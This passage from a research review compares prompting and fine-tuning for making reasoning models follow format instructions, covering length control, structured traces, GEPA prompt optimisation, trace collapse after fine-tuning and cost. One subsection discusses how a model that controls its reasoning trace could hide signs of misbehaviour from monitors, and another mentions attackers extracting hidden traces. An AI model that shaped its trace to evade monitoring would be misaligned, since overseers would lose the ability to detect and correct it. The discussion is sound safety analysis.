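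After this training, the average length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, and within 20% to 40% on unfamiliar tasks. Individual outputs can miss the target by more, because long and short ones cancel out in the average. Accuracy was only about 1% lower than when the same model was trained without length targets. Larger projects have since used the approach. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes adding a stage with the same rewards, and with length limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, after the model's reinforcement learning for reasoning.

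Structure is the most useful format for auditing, but ReasonIF's JSON instruction requires little of it, since a model could comply by putting ordinary prose in a single field. Leng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write each reasoning step like a line of Python, with a name, inputs and outputs. They first trained the model to imitate structured traces written by Claude, then rewarded it for correct answers and correct syntax.

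The test used medical calculations in which the model had to apply a list of rules to a patient's notes. Because every step had a name, a short program could check whether the model had evaluated each rule once. Of the traces, 14.0% failed this check. Those traces led to the right answer 21% of the time, compared with 47% for traces that passed. A failed check is therefore a useful warning, although more than half of the traces that passed also led to wrong answers.

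The structure did not reduce accuracy. The model averaged 59.9% over ten tests, compared with 59.1% for a version trained the same way on ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But the structured model scored only 12.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 53.4% for a distilled version of R1 built on a Qwen2.5 model of similar size. Such a rigid layout may not suit the long, exploratory traces that hard mathematics needs.

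Accuracy held up best in the two studies that rewarded correct answers while teaching the format. It fell in the three studies that used only imitation (Kwon et al., Qi et al. and Puerto et al.). The tasks and formats differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the pattern matches the earlier evidence that imitation does more damage than reinforcement learning.

### Whether control over the trace is desirable

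Some safety researchers would prefer models to remain bad at following format instructions in their reasoning traces, because developers monitor traces for signs of misbehaviour, and a model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to keep those signs out of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) argues that models' weak control over their traces makes monitoring more trustworthy. In an April 2026 note published by METR, which evaluates AI systems, Nishimura-Gasparian reports that a little fine-tuning raises this control slightly, though it remains low.

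Kwon and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a trace in a prescribed format is easier to check and that models that don't follow formatting instructions may hide spurious reasoning. Qi and colleagues add that users can oversee a model's reasoning only if they can read it.

Puerto and colleagues want to control the trace to protect privacy. Models often repeat private details in their traces even when told not to, and an attacker can trick a model into printing a hidden trace. In a test with passwords and other confidential information, swapping adapters raised the share of Qwen3-14B's traces that leaked nothing from 11.8% to 90.0%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, the share fell from 26.1% to 22.3%.

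The two aims conflict most directly over privacy, because a model needs control over what its trace contains to leave out either a password or evidence of misbehaviour. Following an instruction about language or length requires much less control. But Puerto and colleagues found that training on one kind of trace instruction can improve compliance with others, so a developer may not be able to teach only the harmless kinds.

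Puerto and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning partly because rewards that act on the trace might make it less useful for monitoring. That concern also applies to the rewards for length and syntax, although the methods that used them preserved accuracy best.

A developer who only needs a readable or checkable record can leave the trace unformatted and ask for a structured explanation in the final answer, where models follow format instructions much more often. The explanation may not match the reasoning that produced the answer, so it cannot replace the trace for monitoring.

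## How prompting and fine-tuning compare in gains, costs and side effects

Few studies have tried both better prompts and further training on the same model. Kwon and colleagues tried both on the reasoning trace and found that a follow-up message and training on a small dataset raised compliance by similar amounts. The larger comparisons mostly measure task accuracy, so their format results should be read separately from their averages.

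### Automatic prompts against reinforcement learning

In the best-known comparison, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set a program that rewrites prompts against reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. GEPA starts from a short prompt and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from its pool, favouring prompts that do best on at least some examples, even if their average is lower.
2. The model answers three training examples with that prompt. A checker returns a score and a written explanation, such as which constraints the reply broke.
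3. A language model reads the prompt, the replies and the explanations, and writes a new prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores better on the same three examples, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA learns from written explanations, which give it more information than a reward alone. When its budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

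Agrawal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's group-based method and low-rank adapters, allowing 24,000 attempts per task. GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

| Qwen3-8B | Average of six tasks (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and weights | 45.23 | 36.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.91 | 35.88 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 38.61 |
| GEPA, merging its best prompts | 52.40 | 28.23 |

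GEPA's average is almost six points higher than that of reinforcement learning, but most of its lead comes from two document-search tasks. On IFBench, the only test of formatting constraints, GEPA gains the equivalent of five of the 294 test prompts and reinforcement learning loses three, and either change could be due to chance. The drop after merging is equivalent to about 25 prompts, so an automatically written prompt can also do real harm.

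The IFBench result is a weak test of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used only 150 training prompts, taken from the data that Pyatkin and colleagues used to raise a Qwen2.5 model's IFBench score by almost 15 points. Agrawal and colleagues also had the model answer in one call and rewrite the answer to fit the constraints in a second, so both methods started from a system that already had a separate formatting step.

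Prompt optimisation helped GPT-4.1 mini, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, more than it helped Qwen3-8B. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's IFBench score from 47.79% to 52.72%, and adding merging, which had hurt Qwen3-8B, raised it to 55.95%. The study has no reinforcement-learning result for GPT-4.1 mini.

### Replications on newer reasoning models

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, without fine-tuning either. On 250 competition mathematics problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, it helped neither model. For Qwen, it found no prompt better than the one-line prompt it started from.

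Part of DeepSeek's gain in mathematics came from better formatting. The new prompt included instructions to write only the boxed answer, to prefer exact values to decimals, and to write multiple-choice letters in a particular way. The share of replies with a readable boxed answer rose from 90.4% to 94.0%. Some of the unreadable replies may have reached the 4,096-token limit, which included the reasoning trace, before the answer was complete.

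Longer prompts made format compliance worse on HotpotQA, where an answer could be at most 120 characters. DeepSeek complied 97.2% of the time with the one-line prompt, 94.0% with the prompt from the optimiser GEPA and 93.4% with a carefully hand-written one. A second optimiser, SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions, lowered compliance to 86.8%. Its one accepted edit added an instruction to include qualifying phrases, which made the answers longer.

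SkillOpt accepted that edit because it seemed to help on the validation questions. An optimiser that tries many prompts and keeps the best will usually report an improvement, even if none of the prompts is really better. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the size of this false gain as

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation questions, $k$ is the number of prompts tried, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the change in score from question to question. GEPA's run with DeepSeek on HotpotQA had $n = 100$, $k = 9$ and $\sigma = 0.181$, which gives 3.8 points. The winning prompt had gained 1.3 points in validation, and it lost 0.8 on the test questions. The formula is only a rough guide, since successive prompts resemble each other. Even so, a developer who optimises a prompt on 50 or 100 examples should check it on fresh ones before trusting a gain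 of a few points.

Exact format instructions can also be sensitive to the text around them. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to find harmless additions to a prompt that would lower GPT-5 mini's score on AIME problems. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the format instruction cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model ended most replies with the placeholder from the instruction instead of its own answer. Prompts that contain a placeholder should therefore be tested with the kind of irrelevant text that real requests contain.

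### Longer training and combined methods

Reinforcement learning looks much stronger when it runs for longer. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) compared GEPA, reinforcement learning and combinations of the two, again mostly on Qwen3-8B. One of its lead authors also led the GEPA paper. The table shows accuracy at predicting the output of programs (CodeIO) and at checking claims against several documents (HoVer-hard).

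| Method | CodeIO (%) | HoVer-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and weights | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| The two in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Here, reinforcement learning beats GEPA by about ten points on both tasks. The tasks and the number of attempts both differ from those in the GEPA paper. The CodeIO figures come after 1,100 training steps of 256 attempts each, or about 280,000 attempts, nearly 12 times the limit in the GEPA paper. The two papers' results are compatible if prompt optimisation gains more from the first few thousand attempts and reinforcement learning eventually reaches a higher level.

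Tiwari and colleagues found that optimising the prompt before training, an order they take from *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025), was no better than training alone. In a separate test on HoVer-hard, however, using GEPA to optimise the prompt after training raised accuracy from 16.4% to 19.3%, while alternating between training and prompt optimisation reached 21.2%. When the researchers gave the weights from the alternating run a prompt written for the untrained model, accuracy fell to 17.9%. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore expect to revise the prompt afterwards.

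Alternation also changed the model less. At the same accuracy, its token probabilities diverged up to 70% less from the original model's, by a standard measure. This matters to a developer who will need to train the model again, for example on a new schema. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model learned almost nothing from a further 400 steps on HoVer-hard, while a model first trained by alternation learned about as well as the original model. None of the tasks tested format compliance, so it is unclear whether the smaller change also protects instruction-following.

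Prompt optimisation added almost nothing on mathematics, where the researchers started from a different model that was worse at following instructions. They suggest this weakness is the reason, but they did not test it. If they are right, a reasoning model whose training has damaged its instruction-following will also gain less from a better prompt, and may need some retraining first.

### How fine-tuning can switch off reasoning

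The main risk of fine-tuning a reasoning model is that it may stop reasoning. Business records usually contain answers without the thinking behind them, such as a customer's message and the category a clerk chose for it. Li and Debnath (2026), in *Preserving the trace*, a guide published by the cloud-computing company Crusoe, explain what happens when such a record becomes a training example for Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

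1. The chat template, which converts a conversation into the exact text the model reads, finds no reasoning to put in the trace. It writes the marker that opens a trace and, straight after it, the marker that closes one.
2. The category name follows. The whole target is nine tokens long, and three of them make up the empty trace.
3. Training raises the probability of those three tokens along with the rest.
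4. Every record contains the same empty trace, so the model quickly learns to close the trace as soon as it opens.

Gemma 4's template leaves out the markers when there is no reasoning. The model then learns to answer without ever opening a trace.

Crusoe sells computing power for this kind of work, but academic researchers have measured the same effect. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) used low-rank adapters to train four reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. The example answers contained explanations but no reasoning traces. The table shows how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace after training with its template's default treatment of missing reasoning.

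| Model | Default for a missing trace | Valid traces in chemistry (%) | Valid traces in grade-school mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty trace | 0 | 60 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | No markers | 0 | About 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No markers | 0 | 58 |
| Olmo-3-7B | No markers | About 60 | 45 |

The problem was visible in mathematics accuracy but not in chemistry accuracy. In chemistry, Qwen3-8B's and Nemotron's accuracy rose to between 50% and 57% as their traces disappeared, perhaps because they still wrote an explanation in the final answer. In mathematics, which was not in the training data, Qwen3-8B solved 80% of the problems overall and 98% of those where it wrote a valid trace, which implies that it solved about 53% of the rest.

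Some alternatives to the defaults were safer. The distilled Llama model kept valid traces on 71% of chemistry questions and all the mathematics problems when trained with empty traces instead of no markers. Qwen3-8B did better in mathematics with the markers left out. The larger Qwen3-14B also lost its traces in chemistry, but neither study tested a model above 31 billion parameters.

### Keeping the trace

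To supply the missing reasoning, Li and Debnath had three larger models write traces for 900 grade-school problems and kept the traces that reached the right answer. They also tried a second remedy, masking, which removes the empty trace from the loss so that training no longer rewards it. They tested masking alone and with a penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities. The table shows accuracy on 200 new grade-school problems.

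| Training | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (%) | Gemma 4 31B (%) | gpt-oss-20b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Answers only | 34.5 | 67.0 | 31.7 |
| Traces from larger models | 94.5 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| Masking alone | 32.8 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Masking and penalty | 96.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 |

Training on 900 correct answers made all three models far worse at producing correct answers. Using borrowed reasoning traces fixed this for all three. Combining masking with the penalty worked for two models but not for Gemma. Gemma's template writes no empty trace to mask, so Gemma received only the penalty. In gpt-oss, the mask removed a different marker and still worked. A developer can check what a template gives the mask to remove by printing one training example after the template has processed it.

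The two studies disagree about whether masking alone preserves traces. Twist and colleagues found that it preserved many more than ordinary training did, and the distilled Llama model kept valid traces on 62% of chemistry questions. Li and Debnath found no valid traces in mathematics after masking. When they trained Qwen to sort bank customers' messages, 99.4% of its replies had a trace, but nearly all of those traces just stated the answer, which the model then repeated. Their learning rate was ten times higher than Twist and colleagues', and their training answers were labels and numbers without explanations. Either difference could explain the result. Twist and colleagues found that higher learning rates generally made traces disappear faster.

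Training on traces written by another model can also fail. In Twist and colleagues' experiments, traces written by GPT-5 mini preserved reasoning well in three models, but Olmo-3-7B's share of valid traces in mathematics fell to 22%, lower than with no remedy. Choosing traces that resemble the student model's own writing may help. When Li and Debnath kept the candidate trace with the lowest surprisal under the student model, accuracy rose by one to three points for Gemma and gpt-oss and hardly changed for Qwen.

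A natural next step would be to train the model on its own traces that lead to correct answers, or to mix the new examples with ordinary reasoning data, but neither study tried either approach. Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage because the model writes its own trace in every attempt, but a reward that checks only the format does nothing to preserve careful reasoning.

For some tasks, a model can lose the trace without losing accuracy. When the bank's list of categories stayed fixed, training on answers alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 69.3% to 93.3%, ten points higher than training with borrowed traces. When the test included categories absent from training, the model trained this way scored 68.7%, below the untrained model's 72.0%. A developer who needs a fixed set of labels may therefore be better off without the trace, which also makes each reply cheaper. The homework program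 still needs the trace because its problems vary, even though its format is fixed.

### How much of the gain is only format

Fine-tuning may raise a model's accuracy by teaching it to present its answers better, without improving its reasoning. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model not trained to produce a reasoning trace. They define "format" as a step-by-step solution that ends in a boxed answer. They trained the model on only ten examples at a time, some of them deliberately corrupted, and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics tests.

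| Ten training examples | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.76 |
| Worked solutions, correct answers | 64.04 |
| Worked solutions, incorrect answers | 62.58 |
| Worked solutions with steps out of order | 52.36 |
| Worked solutions with garbled text | 51.62 |
| Solutions that belong to other problems | 46.74 |
| Final answers only | 8.30 |

Examples with wrong answers produced 94% of the gain that correct ones did. Ten examples can hardly teach a model mathematics, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned to imitate a layout. The gain can still be real, because writing out the steps helps an ordinary model solve the problem. The model may also have learned to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much each effect contributed. Training on final answers alone also badly hurt this model, even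 though it had no reasoning trace to lose.

Yang and colleagues also compared training with few-shot prompting. Putting two worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy on four of the five tests, including a fall from 57.7% to 28.1% on grade-school problems. They take this as evidence for fine-tuning, but the comparison is uneven because training used ten examples and the prompt only two, and a base model has little training in using a prompt. The original model's reported score on college mathematics also differs between tables, at 21.6% in one and 37.5% in another. The result is weak evidence about reasoning models that already write out their steps. For those models, the useful finding is that a handful of examples can teach a layout.

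### A worked cost example

Developers pay for a prompt with every request, but for a tuning run only once per model. An application that sends 1,500 tokens of instructions and examples with each of a million requests, for example, uses 1.5 billion input tokens on them. That prompt length is realistic. GEPA's mathematics prompt for Qwen3.8-27B brought the average input to 1,414 tokens, and *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports a 1,599-token GEPA prompt that replaced a hand-written one of 358 tokens and improved the checking of tool calls by 1.5 to 2.8 points.

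The prices here are illustrative. Let input cost \$1 per million tokens, and let a tuning run cost \$1,000, made up of \$100 for a day on one GPU and \$900 for staff to prepare examples and test the result. A day is about what each of Twist and colleagues' runs took, including evaluation. With a prompt of $L$ tokens, a price of $p$ per token and a cost of $F$ per tuning run, fine-tuning pays for itself after

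$$N = \frac{F}{L\,p} = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}500 \times 0.000001} \approx 667{,}000 \text{ requests}$$

| Over one million requests | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | \$1,500 | \$1,000 |
| Model replaced once | \$1,500 | \$2,000 |
| Model replaced once, repeated input at a tenth of the price | \$150 | \$2,000 |

The last row assumes a discount for caching, where the service stores the unchanging part of the prompt. With that discount, fine-tuning would need almost 6.7 million requests per model to pay for itself. The example also favours fine-tuning by assuming that the tuned model costs no more to run and needs none of the 1,500 tokens. The main studies did not test these assumptions.

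Prompts may also need rewriting when the model changes, but they are easier to carry over than adapters, which fit only the weights they were trained on. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average over six tasks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself. On IFBench, the gains were only 2.0 and 4.9 points, respectively. All the GEPA runs for GPT-4.1 mini on the six tasks together cost only \$86.

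With a reasoning model, output length can affect cost more than prompt length. In Giummarra and colleagues' mathematics test, GEPA's prompt added about 1,250 input tokens per request to Qwen3.8-27B but shortened the output, including the reasoning trace, from about 1,220 tokens to 840. Total tokens rose by 63%, but if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the bill would fall by about 10%. A developer should therefore compare the total cost per request before paying for a tuning run to shorten the prompt.

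Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, but developers can fine-tune a closed model only if its provider offers tuning as a service. Agrawal and colleagues note that many applications cannot fine-tune the largest or best models, and give this as one reason to optimise prompts. Developers may then have to choose between a fine-tuned weaker model and a well-prompted stronger one, and none of these experiments compares the two. Even if a provider offers tuning, developers need to know whether the training examples can include reasoning traces, because training on answers alone can do harm.

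### A trial that would settle the comparison

A fair trial would take one open-weight reasoning model and one strict format, such as the homework program's five fields, and compare six treatments:

- a one-line prompt that includes the schema
- a hand-written prompt with examples
- a prompt optimised by GEPA
- supervised fine-tuning with traces the model wrote itself
- reinforcement learning that rewards both a correct answer and a valid format
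- reinforcement learning in alternation with GEPA

Each automatic method should get the same number of attempts, and the comparison should be repeated at several totals from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand, since the ranking seems to depend on that number. Every treatment should be tested with and without constrained decoding, which alone might remove most of the differences in format.

Researchers would measure format compliance and task accuracy separately, along with the share of valid traces, cost per request and change in IFEval score. About 1,600 test problems would be enough to detect a three-point difference when compliance is near 90%. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results vary by chance. Researchers would then change one field in the schema, and later replace the model with its successor, each time recording the cost of restoring each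 method's earlier score.
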